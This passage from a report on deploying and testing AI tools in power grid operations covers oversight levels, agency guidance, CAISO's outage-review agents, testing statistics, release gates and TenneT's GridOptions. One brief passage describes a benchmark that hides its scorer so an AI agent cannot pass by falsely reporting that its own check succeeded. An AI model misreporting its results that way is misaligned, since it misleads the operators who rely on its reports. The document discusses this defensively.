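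| Act within fixed limits | Operates that one switch whenever the load passes a set value | Every permitted action is safe in the worst credible conditions, and the automatic stop works |

CISA advises companies that use a tool to flag problems to compare its false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose 1% of 500 outage requests contain a serious error. A tool that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound requests produces about 54 flags, of which only four or five are real. Analysts with a day to spare can tolerate this many false alarms, but operators in an emergency probably cannot.

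Human approval can become a formality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem for agents that ask permission before acting. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, requires the person approving to be competent, see the evidence and its uncertainty, and have enough time. If those conditions aren't met, the company should not count the approval as oversight.

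If operators can veto a tool's actions but don't have to approve them, the actions they don't have time to check go ahead anyway. Suppose checking an action takes four minutes and the tool proposes 20 in an hour. The operator can check only 15. The other five would wait if each action needed approval, but they go ahead unchecked if the operator has only a veto, probably at the busiest time of the day.

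A tool at the top level can be as simple as a protection relay. The company mainly has to prove that the limits are safe, which is often easier than proving that a model's outputs are good. Proving the limits safe becomes much harder when they depend on the state of the rest of the grid, as they do for most switching.

A single tool can have different levels of authority for different actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* assigns a maximum level to each class of action. A grid company could therefore let a tool recommend changes to next week's planned outages but only retrieve procedures during an emergency. ASD's ACSC advises companies to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to have people, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

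Companies also need a way to reduce a tool's autonomy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls for returning to lower levels of automation after a fault and letting people control the system in fine detail. ASD's ACSC likewise recommends extending an agent's autonomy gradually and withdrawing it after failures.

Utilities need records to set and adjust limits on what an AI tool may do. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Without such records, a utility has no evidence to justify giving a tool more authority and may not be able to tell when to reduce it.

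### What the nine agencies advise

The most detailed official advice on these choices is the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and eight other agencies published on 3 December 2025. It sets out four principles for companies. The first is to understand AI and train staff in its risks. The second is to examine the case for each use, including what happens to the data and what the supplier controls. The third is to set up governance and assurance, which covers the order of testing and the thresholds for returning to systems without AI. The fourth is to build in human oversight and ways for the system to fail safely.

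The agencies advise limiting, but not banning, AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. They cite safety concerns and the risk that AI responds too slowly, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Recommendations from a tool that only gives advice can go through the company's existing process for approving changes. If AI alters the control logic itself, the agencies want safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. This advice could be compatible with all six levels of the ladder, but it gives little help in deciding which equipment could justify the top two.

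They take a firmer position on safety decisions, which they say language models should almost certainly not make. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the position does not cover every decision in a control room. It also does not define what counts as making a decision. A model that summarises an emergency procedure leaves the choice to the operator, but the operator may have nothing else to rely on. They also warn that false information given to decision-makers can lead to unsafe conditions and damaged equipment. A cautious company would therefore apply the rule to any safety advice that its operators have no time to verify, even though better language models may invent less.

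The guidance is voluntary. Cyber security agencies wrote it, and most of the companies they thank for contributing sell security or network products. This may be why the guidance is more specific about connections and data than about how an operator should weigh a recommendation.

The December 2025 guidance on operational technology appears not to have been revised as of early December 2026. In October, ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* still cited that version when it reported on new advice from the US National Security Agency. The closest thing to an update is the guidance on AI agents that ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies, including CISA, published on 1 May 2026. It is stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but it covers office and business computing and refers readers to the earlier document for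 operational technology. Agents that read outage requests on a business network and advise a control room do not fit neatly into either category.

### Read-only access and outward-only data

A written limit on a tool's authority is easy to forget or relax. Limits built into the network are harder to get around.

The simplest limit is read-only access. The tool's account can read measurements, but the control system rejects any command from it. This stops the tool from operating a switch by mistake, but an administrator can change the setting in a minute. The tool also keeps a permanent connection into the OT network, which an intruder who took over the tool could try to exploit.

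CISA therefore prefers that operators push data out of the OT network. A computer inside the network copies selected readings to a separate server, and the AI tool works from those copies. A firewall blocks any connection that starts outside the OT network. A company that wants more certainty can install a data diode, which has only a transmitter on the inside and only a receiver on the outside, so no signal can physically travel back.

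Such a connection also limits the tool's authority level. A tool that receives copied data can retrieve, flag and recommend, but it cannot place a command on the operator's screen or operate a switch. To give it more authority, the company would have to build a new connection, which requires a budget, an engineer and someone's signature, so this is hard to do by accident. A data diode does not prevent the operator from typing in a bad recommendation by hand.

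A copy of the data that is five minutes old is good enough for reviewing tomorrow's outages but may be useless in an emergency. Copying also puts sensitive information in a second place. CISA warns that network diagrams and equipment lists are especially valuable to attackers because they stay accurate for years.

Companies can only limit the AI they know about. CISA notes that suppliers increasingly build AI into operational technology (OT) devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. It advises buyers to sign contracts that require suppliers to give a full account of AI features, and to keep the ability to switch those features off.

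### California's outage-review agents

CAISO's outage-review tool, which OATI sells as Genie, is a well-documented example of a cautious first use. Development began with several months of meetings with more than 200 CAISO staff, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. By July 2025, staff were testing four agents separately. One picked out important keywords in requests and free-text notes, and another searched for similar past outages.

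In CAISO's own account, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote during the 2025 pilot that the tool would detect anomalies in requests and recommend next steps, and that operators would keep the final decision. CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), still called it a pilot that December in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. Khuhro reports that it was in live use by the time of a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal.

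The tool's agents stay on the lower half of the ladder. One answers questions about procedures and cites its sources. Another writes a nightly report that flags anomalies, and a third monitors critical outages and sends alerts. OATI calls some agents autonomous because events can trigger them without a request from staff. According to Khuhro, reviewers keep final authority, and no agent approves outages or sends commands to equipment.

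The well-known figures come from a talk by CAISO's Gopinathan at that conference, as Khuhro reported it. RC West receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing the requests takes about 40 analyst hours a day, or about three and a half minutes per request. Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, or about a second per request. CAISO's article contains none of these numbers, and RC West's February 2026 presentation does not mention Genie. The only public source for the figures seems to be the company that sells Genie.

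The 40 hours are people's work and the eight minutes are computer time, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Analysts still have to read the reports, investigate the flags and make the decisions, and Khuhro does not report how many hours that takes. In July 2025, CAISO had chosen time as its first measure of success but was still working out how long a review took without the tool.

Even an accurate figure for time saved would not show how many problems the tool misses. Suppose analysts in the earlier example, with 500 requests and serious errors in five of them, came to review only the flagged requests. With a tool that catches 90% of the errors, they would review 54 requests in about three hours and miss one serious error every two nights. With a tool that catches only half, they would miss five every two nights, but they would save slightly more time because they would have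 only 52 requests to review.

Later checks would catch some of these errors, but Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan explain that the information in each request also feeds CAISO's forward-looking studies. If a request names the wrong line or return date, and neither the tool nor an analyst notices, the day-ahead contingency analysis will probably contain the same mistake.

When someone at the conference asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, the panel recommended comparing the tool with established methods, testing it separately for each use and each area of the grid, and keeping people as a second line of defence. The advice is reasonable, but it does not include a miss rate, and neither CAISO nor OATI appears to have published one.

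CAISO could measure the tool's miss rate by having analysts fully review a random sample of unflagged requests without seeing the tool's report. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than one serious error a week, in about 3,500 requests, analysts would need to review about 10,500 unflagged requests and find no serious errors. At three and a half minutes each, that would take about 600 hours, or 15 days of CAISO's previous workload. Analysts also overlook errors, so the true miss rate could be somewhat higher than the rate found in the sample.

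## Testing without experimenting on the live system

Analysts can count the errors an outage-review tool misses by checking the requests themselves. A tool that recommends actions is harder to test, because the quality of its advice depends on how the grid would have responded. Before anyone acts on that advice, a company can test the tool with historical replay, simulation, a digital twin, hardware in the loop, an operator training simulator and shadow running, listed roughly from least to most realistic.

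Nearly all published tests concern power grids. Many involve topology optimisers, which relieve overloaded lines by switching lines in or out or rearranging connections inside a substation.

### Historical replay

Historical replay means running the tool on recorded past situations and judging what it would have advised. It is cheap because a grid company already stores much of the data, no operator has to leave the control desk, and a computer can process a year of records quickly.

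A test on archived data is fair only if the tool is given no more information than operators had at the time. Suppose the archive holds the measured wind output for 18:00, but operators at noon had only a forecast. A tool that is given the measurement has an advantage it will never have in use. The company also has to keep some days of data out of the supplier's training set and use them for the test.

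Archived data contains errors too. Christian Merz of Elia Group, which runs the Belgian grid and part of Germany's, lists inconsistent data among the obstacles to building a test environment from a real network. His slides are collected in TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023).

Results can also depend heavily on which moments the company replays. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) tests an optimiser on operational data from European grids, using one moment from one historic day for each grid. The same optimisation gave vastly different results at other moments. A company that replays only a few interesting moments therefore learns little about how the tool would perform during the rest of the year.

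### The outcome nobody observes

Suppose that at 17:00 on a recorded day, the operator paid a power station to reduce its output, and a threatened line stayed within its limit. Given the same data, the tool would have opened a switch instead. The archive records only what followed the operator's action, so it can't show what would have happened if the switch had been opened, and shadow running has the same limitation.

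Let *x* be the state of the grid, *h* the operator's action, *t* the tool's action, and *Y*(*x*, *a*) the result of taking action *a* in state *x*. The company wants to know

*Y*(*x*, *t*) − *Y*(*x*, *h*)

but it observes only the second term, except when the two actions are the same. It has to simulate the first, so the test is only as good as the simulator.

Once the tool's action at 17:00 differs from the recorded one, the record for 17:05 describes a grid in a different state, and the gap widens with every step. The test can still use recorded demand and wind, because they do not depend on which switches are open. However, the line flows need recalculating, and so do operators' later responses to them. After an hour of five-minute steps, much of the historical test is simulation.

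How much missing outcomes matter depends on the tool's authority level. Procedure lookup has none, because the correct page is the same whatever the operator did, and demand forecasts have almost none. Warnings are harder to test. If a tool warns at 16:00 of an overload at 18:00, and an operator who has noticed the same trend reroutes power at 17:00, the overload never happens and the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

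Counting how often the tool agrees with the operator is a poor substitute for simulation, because it rewards a tool for repeating operators' mistakes and counts better recommendations as errors. If the two agree in 95 cases out of 100, the other five are the ones worth studying, but the company has no record of what would have happened in those cases if the operator had followed the tool's recommendation.

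### Simulators and digital twins

A simulator calculates the effect of an action from the physics of the network. It can also create situations missing from the archived records, such as losing two lines in a storm while a third is out for maintenance. Its results can be wrong if its model of the network is inaccurate.

Many topology tools rely on DC power flow, which simplifies the full AC power flow calculation by leaving out voltage. According to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, DC results are typically within 1–2% of AC results, but errors can reach about 25%. A line that the DC calculation puts at 90% of its limit is therefore probably between 88% and 92%, but could be above 112%.

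On a network the size of Britain's, the full calculation takes about 18 times as long as the simplified model. Suppliers commonly search with the simplified model and then check the best candidates with the full one. The simplified model cannot detect voltage problems, so a test that stops after the first stage will never find one, however many cases it covers.

A simulator can still provide a better standard for judging a tool than the operator's own choice. Using data from the Dutch grid company TenneT, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) computes all the best switching plans for a day, meaning those that no other allowed plan beats on every objective. A company could measure how far a learned tool's plans fall short of these. The comparison would cover only overloads under the N-1 rule in the simplified model.

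The software that scores an AI tool should be separate from the tool. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a test for AI agents that carry out grid studies, hides its scoring program from the model. The model can call public simulation tools within a fixed budget, and the hidden program then recalculates the effects of the model's final actions, so the model cannot pass by reporting that its own check succeeded.

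Some researchers replace the physics simulation with a machine-learned model that imitates it and runs faster. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (2025) describes a competition to build these models for power grids. The organisers removed two entries from the ranking because the entrants had pursued speed and completely neglected the other criteria. A company therefore has to test a learned simulator before using it to evaluate a tool.

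A digital twin is a simulator kept up to date with live measurements from the real network, so its simulations start from the grid's current state, including any outages, instead of a standard model. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Ben Kroposki of the National Laboratory of the Rockies proposes pairing a digital twin with a language model to automate outage studies, running 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes.

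A digital twin reproduces errors in its input data. In the hypothetical blackout, a twin that took its breaker positions from the same faulty records would have shown the same switching to be safe. Keeping the models consistent is also expensive. NESO found that topology tools generally weren't integrated with companies' control systems, and it estimated that full automation would cost £50–100 million over several years. That figure covers far more than testing, but much of the work of aligning models and data has to happen before a realistic test can start.

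Results from one digital twin also do not automatically transfer to another grid. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, released their control-room assistant with its test software and network model. They expect anyone who applies it to another system to produce new measurements there.

### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real devices to a simulated grid. The simulator calculates the voltage and current at a protection relay, an amplifier feeds them to the relay, and the relay's response goes back into the simulation. The test can reveal a command that arrives too late or a relay that disconnects a line when the software model predicted it would not.

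A laboratory has room for only a few devices, so most of the grid is still simulated with equations. The equipment is also expensive and needs specialists. Idaho National Laboratory, however, has a physical test grid that runs at up to 138,000 volts, a real transmission voltage. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes plans to test AI-based grid technology there.

These tests add little for a tool that finds procedures or comments on next week's outages, but a company would struggle to justify skipping them for a tool that operates switches without approval.

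### Operator training simulators

In a training simulator, people respond to an invented emergency at realistic control desks. This can show whether they understand the AI's advice and have time to use it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State, has two simulated control rooms for this purpose.

In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) used one of them to test an early prototype that recommended remedies for problems found by contingency analysis. Over three part-days, one engineer with control-room experience worked through scenarios of about ten minutes each, with and without the tool. His completion times did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

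The test exposed faults that no power-flow calculation would have found. The tool identified equipment by the numbers in the grid model, but operators know substations by name. Some of its advice also departed from normal operating practice. The study had only one participant, so it is better evidence about that prototype than about AI recommendations in general.

PNNL is now planning to record which screens operators open after a simulated event, and in what order. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, gives two scores. Content accuracy is

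*TP*/(*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* counts the steps an operator shares with an ideal sequence, *FP* the extra steps and *FN* the missing ones. If the ideal has five steps, and an operator takes four of them plus two others, the score is 4/7, or 57%. Order accuracy is the largest number of shared steps taken in the right order, divided by the number of shared steps.

A company could compare these scores with and without an AI tool, but it should interpret the first one carefully. An operator who opens an extra screen to check the tool's advice scores lower than one who accepts it unchecked, unless the ideal sequence includes that step.

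The main expense of simulator training is operators' time. Fallon's example course takes 12 hours, so training eight operators takes them away from the desk for a total of 96 hours, which the company has to cover. In 12 hours, each operator could complete at most 72 ten-minute trials, far too few to measure a rare failure. Operators in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, which is seldom true on a quiet night shift.

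### Shadow running

Shadow running means running the tool on live data without its output affecting operations. It is the most realistic test available before a company lets operators see the tool's advice.

Shadow running shows whether the tool copes with live data, which can arrive late, out of order or not at all. Archived data may have been tidied since. Alexander Anderson of PNNL warned a 2026 conference that stale or poorly managed data lead AI agents to invalid answers, Khuhro reports. Shadow running also shows whether the tool answers soon enough. If an operator has 15 minutes to clear an overload, advice that takes 12 minutes leaves three to check it and carry it out. Nobody can tune the tool to the test days in advance, because they have not happened yet.

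Shadow running does not show what would have happened if operators had followed the tool's advice, and it tests the tool only in situations that arise during the trial. A trial in a mild winter does not test how the tool performs in a severe one. Operators also must not see the tool's output, because it would influence their actions, and their agreement with the tool would then be weak evidence that its advice is good.

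Running simulations usually costs much less than having experts review them. If a tool makes 40 recommendations a day and four differ from the operator's decisions, the company has 1,460 disagreements a year to simulate and judge. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 730 hours of expert time.

### How many clean days are enough?

A run of tests without a failure does not prove a failure rate of zero. If the tool fails in a share *p* of independent cases, the chance of seeing *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

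(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* the logarithm is close to −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

which statisticians call the rule of three. A year of daily plans without a failure gives a bound of 3/365, or 0.8%, which still allows about three bad plans a year. The same rule gave the earlier figure of 150,000 clean days, about 411 years, for a rate below 1 in 50,000. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

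Even these figures are optimistic, because the cases are seldom independent. Weather persists from day to day, and a line that is out for three weeks makes those 21 days partly the same test. If the days in each block of ten were so alike that the tool would pass all ten or fail all ten, a year would contain only about 37 separate cases, and the bound would be 8%.

*AgentiGrid* (2026) tested a language-model agent that set up and ran grid simulations. The agent issued the correct commands in all 120 sessions, so by the rule of three its failure rate is below 2.5% with 95% confidence. But the sessions used four different language models. If each model ran 30 sessions, the bound for any one of them is 10%. Both bounds apply only to tasks like the one repeated in these sessions, which was relatively simple.

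The simulator can also miss some of the tool's bad advice. If it exposes only a share *d*, then *n* days with no bad advice detected put an upper bound of 3/(*dn*) on the rate of bad advice. At *d* = ½, a 
year with none detected gives a bound of 1.6% instead of 0.8%. For mistakes that the tool and simulator share, *d* is zero, and no number of such days can rule them out.

Companies therefore add test cases chosen for their difficulty. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announces Stormbreaker, a test bed that can make a scenario progressively harder until the language model fails. Stormbreaker can also change one factor at a time, such as the instructions or the available tools, to show which ones affect the result.

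Stress cases are not drawn at random, so a tool that fails three out of 20 does not have a 15% failure rate in normal use. The company can sometimes correct for this if it knows how common the stress conditions are. Suppose severe storms occur on 1% of days, and the tool passes 300 independent simulated storm days. Its failure rate in storms is then below 1%, and storms add less than 1 in 10,000 to its overall failure rate. The company still needs separate evidence for the other 99% of days.

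Physical checks can reduce risk more than extra testing. If bad advice occurs on fewer than 0.8% of days, and a separate power-flow check misses one bad recommendation in 100, bad advice gets through on fewer than about 1 day in 12,000. This estimate holds only if the check's misses are unrelated to the tool's errors. Limits on the tool's authority reduce the risk from bad advice that still gets through, by restricting the tool to uses where people have time to notice a mistake and can reverse it.

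### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The best-known public tests of AI for grid operation are a series of competitions that the French grid company RTE launched in 2019. Programs had to keep a simulated grid running, mainly by switching. RTE hoped to attract researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward.

The first edition of the Learning to Run a Power Network challenge ran for six weeks on a network of 20 lines. Programs acted at five-minute intervals, and the organisers judged them on ten secret scenarios. Reinforcement learning achieved the best results, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that one of the 2020 editions used 59 lines.

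The late-2020 edition is the best documented. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its two tracks. In one, an automated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, programs faced unfamiliar mixes of renewable and conventional generation. Programs could choose among more than 70,000 switching actions and also change generators' output.

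Each program ran 24 simulated weeks. A program scored −100 for a week if the grid blacked out immediately, 0 if it lasted as long as a program that did nothing, and 80 if it finished the week. Another 20 points were available for reducing operating costs, but no program earned any of them.

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks, scoring 59.26 and 51.06. The organisers' own rule-based program scored about 25 on the first. Marot and colleagues called some of the winner's moves seemingly superhuman. The winner failed to finish nine of the 24 weeks on the opponent track, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high, and seven weeks on the other track, all with a high share of renewables. Some of those weeks may have been impossible to finish.

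A simple program that used no machine learning came second on the renewables track, with 49.32 points. It simulated a fixed list of 200 actions and picked from them. On both tracks, every top-ten program simulated its candidate actions before choosing one, including the programs that used learning. One team scored ten points lower on the hidden scenarios than on the practice ones, which is a good reason to keep test data away from suppliers.

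Later editions of the competition had mixed results. In 2022 a program based on AlphaZero, the game-playing method, came first, but the programs in second and third place used no learning. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) reports that a learned policy used alone kept the grid running for 50% of the time steps, compared with 61% for a brute-force search. Paying generators to change their output kept it running for 74.5%, but at a much higher cost. The winner of the 2023 edition at Delft scored 58.98, on different scenarios from those used in 2020.

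van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, combined the most promising learning techniques and tested them on a small network. Without an opponent, their combined program finished 94% of scenarios. A version trained against an opponent finished none and survived less than 9% of the time steps, although the opponent may have been unreasonably harsh. Neither version beat a greedy search that simulates the available actions and takes the best one.

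### What the competitions left out

By default, a competition program failed only when customers lost power or part of the network became isolated. Real grid companies must also satisfy the N-1 rule. If two parallel lines were each at 70% of their limits, a competition program could leave them that way until one failed, but a grid operator would have to act beforehand. The opponent gave programs some reason to be cautious, but van der Sar and colleagues still describe the N-1 standard as stricter.

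The simulation also gave programs an unusually accurate view of the network, showing its complete state at every step. Programs could test an action with the same kind of power-flow calculation that the simulator then used to determine the result. They did not know future demand or the next line failure, but they never had to deal with a breaker recorded in the wrong position. The simulator also managed voltage and balanced supply and demand for them.

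At the Delft workshop, Davide Barbieri of TenneT listed further differences. TenneT's grid model changes constantly. The company needs a plan for the whole day with few switching operations, and its operators want several options they can understand. Merz added that the calculations had to become much faster before they could handle a network the size of Elia's.

Researchers still use the competition grids. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses one to compare its method with an adapted version of the program that won the IDF AI challenge, a separate 2023 contest in the series. Such tests are sensible for comparing algorithms, but a high score is little help in deciding whether a particular company should install one.

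### Laboratory work in 2025 and 2026

Recent news from the large test facilities is mostly about plans. In May PNNL (2026) launched a programme to try AI tools in its simulated control room, and said it hoped this would make utilities more confident in using them. In July PNNL (2026) announced the evaluation with Amazon. According to AZoM, the evaluation may cover power shut-offs during wildfires and keeping supplies going in a hurricane. Neither announcement includes test results, and none seem to have appeared by early December.

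PNNL has finished some related work, but it concerns training. Operators from four utilities answered questions during simulated events, and a trainer rated their awareness of the situation on a five-point scale. *Connecting Minds* (Chen and Anderson, 2025), PNNL's report on language models, proposes twenty uses for them without testing any. In July 2026, PNNL and other laboratories were still evaluating the need for a shared national test bed, according to PNNL's *The Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center Marks 20 Years of Advancing Grid Innovation* (2026).

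Idaho's programme was at a similar stage in August 2025. At its first workshop, many suppliers acknowledged that they could not systematically evaluate the risks of the AI products they were eager to sell. Stormbreaker is further along because the software exists, but its announcement includes no scores.

The European AI4REALNET project has produced a test protocol for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios and software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures. The project also has procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, but its summary of work up to September 2025 reports no results from operators.

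In December 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, published the results of quizzing leading language models on what grid engineers should know. The models did poorly on hard, open-ended questions, according to *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025). Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and a quiz cannot show how a model would behave with live data and a simulator to check its answers.

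Some topology tools have gone beyond the laboratory. TenneT's GridOptions suggests switching plans for the next day, and *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple plans could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. The tool screened its options with fast power-flow calculations. At that time it covered only eight substations and was too slow to use during the day.

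NESO counted 13 grid companies with partly developed topology tools in operation and found evidence of savings of up to $100 million. But it concluded that the tools were still confined to test environments or limited control-room support, and that support staff usually had to run the simulations and pass the advice to operators. The savings figure also relies on an estimate of what the same days would have cost without the switching.

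## Releasing the tool in stages

After testing, the operating company has to decide who may use the tool, for which decisions and in which part of the network. It can widen that permission in stages separated by gates. At each gate, named people must accept stated evidence before the tool moves to the next stage. The company should write down each gate's requirements before the trial starts, because people who have spent a year on a project tend to find reasons to accept whatever results it produced.

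### Four stages

For a tool that recommends switching on a power grid, the release plan could look like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Who signs | What the company logs | What sends the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Good results in historical replay and simulation, including stress cases | Head of grid analysis | Inputs, software version, advice, run time and what operators did | Late or missing advice; errors that simulation should have caught |
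| Advice in one area | Shadow running through the hardest season; plans at least as good as operators' own | Head of the control room and the engineer responsible for the grid model | The same, plus every acceptance or refusal and the reason | Advice that would have broken the N-1 rule; operators no longer consulting the tool |
| Advice across the system | A year of advice in the first area; shadow running in each new one | Director of operations | The same for each area, plus effects on neighbouring networks | Too many errors in one area, which returns that area to shadow running |
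| Limited automatic action | Proof that every permitted action is safe in the worst credible conditions; a tested automatic stop | Chief executive | Every action, its trigger and its effect | Any action outside the limits; a failed stop |

The project manager presents the evidence but should not sign off, because a refusal would count as their own failure. More senior people sign off on the later gates because more is at stake.

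Before extending the tool from one area to the whole system, the company has to test the areas' plans in combination, as well as repeating the first trial in each new area. Two switching plans that are each safe alone can cause an overload together, because each changes the flows that the other relies on.

Many tools should never reach the last stage, because it is hard to prove that fixed limits are safe for most switching. At each gate, the company should also check again whether a conventional tool would do. The German engineering association VDE wants this comparison made for every use of AI in grid control.

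### A gate with the numbers filled in

Suppose a grid company has shadow-run a tool for 180 days in one area. Each evening the tool proposed a switching plan for the next day. On 60 of those days, the usual configuration would have broken the N-1 rule. These are the invented results at the gate between shadow running and advice:

| Requirement | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan ready by 21:00 | 95% of days | 174 of 180 days (97%) | Yes |
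| Plan keeps the grid within limits on congested days | More days than operators' own plans | 51 of 60, against 44 | Yes |
| Plan would have caused a new overload | Never | Once | No |
| Operators reject deliberately bad plans in a simulator | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | Yes |
| Shifts have practised working without the tool | All 5 | All 5 | Yes |

Engineers filled in the second and third rows by simulating each plan with the demand and generation measured the next day. Only the tool's plan worked on ten congested days, and only the operators' plan worked on three. If the tool and the operators planned equally well, a result at least this favourable to the tool would occur about 5% of the time, so the tool's advantage is probably real.

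The tool produced the harmful plan on a day when a maintenance outage changed after the tool had read the outage list. With one failure in 180 days, the 95% upper bound on the daily failure rate is 4.7/180, or 2.6%. At that rate, the tool would produce nine or ten harmful plans a year.

The signatories could refuse and order another 180 days. If the tool would save €8,000 on each congested day, that delay costs about €480,000. They could instead approve a narrower use, in which the tool hides its plan whenever the outage list has changed since the tool read it. If 140 of the 180 days had no such change, and none of those 140 produced a harmful plan, the bound is 3/140, or 2.1%. That figure is slightly optimistic because the signatories chose the exclusion after seeing the failure.

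The narrower approval is defensible if operators still check each plan in a simulator that uses the current outage list. The signatories should record that the tool missed a requirement, explain why they went ahead, and set a date to revisit the decision.

### How GridOptions finds its plans

The best-documented release of this kind is TenneT's GridOptions. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024) describe the first version in *GridOptions Tool*. They built it for a part of the 110-kilovolt network where cheap land had attracted many solar parks. Power there had begun to flow in patterns unfamiliar to operators. Congestion elsewhere in the Netherlands had already led TenneT to refuse new connections and postpone maintenance.

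The tool relieves overloaded lines by changing the connections inside substations. Lines enter a substation and connect to a busbar, a heavy metal conductor. Many substations have two busbars joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits one junction into two, so power has to take different routes through the network. With the right lines on each busbar, this reduces the current on the overloaded line.

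TenneT limited the first version to nine controllable substations, with at most three couplers open at once. Suppose each substation can be split in ten ways. The number of configurations with up to three splits is then

1 + 9 × 10 + 36 × 10² + 84 × 10³ = 87,691,

where 9, 36 and 84 are the numbers of ways to choose one, two or three substations out of nine. With 40 substations the same sum gives almost ten million.

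GridOptions starts with the simplified DC calculation. It discards configurations that leave a busbar with fewer than two connections or would let a single failure cut off part of the network. For the rest, it computes the flows at every time step of the next day, both with everything in service and after each possible failure. It uses factors that give the change in flow when a line fails or a substation splits, which is faster than solving the whole network again.

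This produces far too many configurations to search directly, so the next step keeps only the most stable ones. For each configuration, the tool counts how many time steps in a row it stays within limits. The tool selects the longest-lasting configuration first, then finds the time step with the fewest selected configurations and adds the longest-lasting one that works there. It repeats this until every time step has enough choices. The developers call this step "Tetris selection", after the block-fitting game.

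The third step searches for plans, meaning sequences of configurations over the day. A plan's total cost is roughly

Σ (*w*₁*L*₀ + *w*₂*L*₁ + *w*₃*s* + *w*₄*o* + *w*₅*d*),

added up over all time steps. *L*₀ is the line loading with everything in service and *L*₁ the loading after the worst single failure. The other terms measure complexity: *s* is 1 if the configuration changes at that step and 0 if not, *o* is the number of open couplers, and *d* is the amount of switching needed to get there from the previous configuration.

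The weights *w* express priorities. A high *w*₃ favours leaving the grid alone, while a high *w*₂ favours switching whenever that lowers the risk from a failure. Nobody can fix the right weights in advance, so the tool draws many random sets and uses a standard shortest-path method to find the best plans for each. It also includes every configuration that works unchanged all day. Random drawing can miss good plans unless the tool draws a very large number of sets. The exact method described earlier, from *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, takes its objectives from GridOptions and could show how many good plans are missed.

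Many of the resulting plans are nearly identical, for instance using the same two configurations but switching between them an hour later. The fourth step groups plans by the substations they use, which usually gives four or five groups. From each group it keeps the best plan on each objective, the best on average and a few that switch least often. About 20 to 30 varied plans remain.

Finally, the commercial simulator that TenneT already uses for operations runs a full AC calculation on these plans, including each single failure. Operators see the results in a table with the hours of the day across the top and colours marking high loadings. They can open any plan to see which line would overload after which failure and which switches to move.

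This version contains no machine learning, which the developers mention only as a way to speed up the tool later. Its errors are easier to trace than a neural network's. But because the DC steps ignore voltage, they might discard a sound plan and select only plans that the full check rejects.

### What the plans achieved

Viebahn and colleagues report that a fairly simple plan, with few switching times and few substations, is often enough to achieve the 10–20% cut in line loading mentioned earlier. In their example, switching two substations in the morning removed all of the day's overloads except in one time step. They also found the plans significantly better than the ones operators usually considered.

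A reduction of 10–20% does not always remove the overload. If a failure would push a line to 115% of its limit, a 10% reduction brings it down to 103.5% and a 20% reduction to 92%. The line needs a reduction of about 13% to get back within its limit. If the reduction is less than that, the operator still has to pay for a change in generation, though a smaller one.

The developers promised a separate analysis of many congested days, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Without it, the figure shows only what good plans can do in the simulator, not how often operators used them or how much money TenneT saved. The paper also warns that next-day forecasts are usually flawed, and recommends checking plans afterwards against real-time data.

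### A fixed shortlist instead of fresh plans

The most important choice in the first release was to leave most of the algorithm out of the daily routine. Calculating new plans every evening could take longer than the hour or so that operators would accept. Operators would also have had to understand an unfamiliar set of plans each night before they could safely use any.

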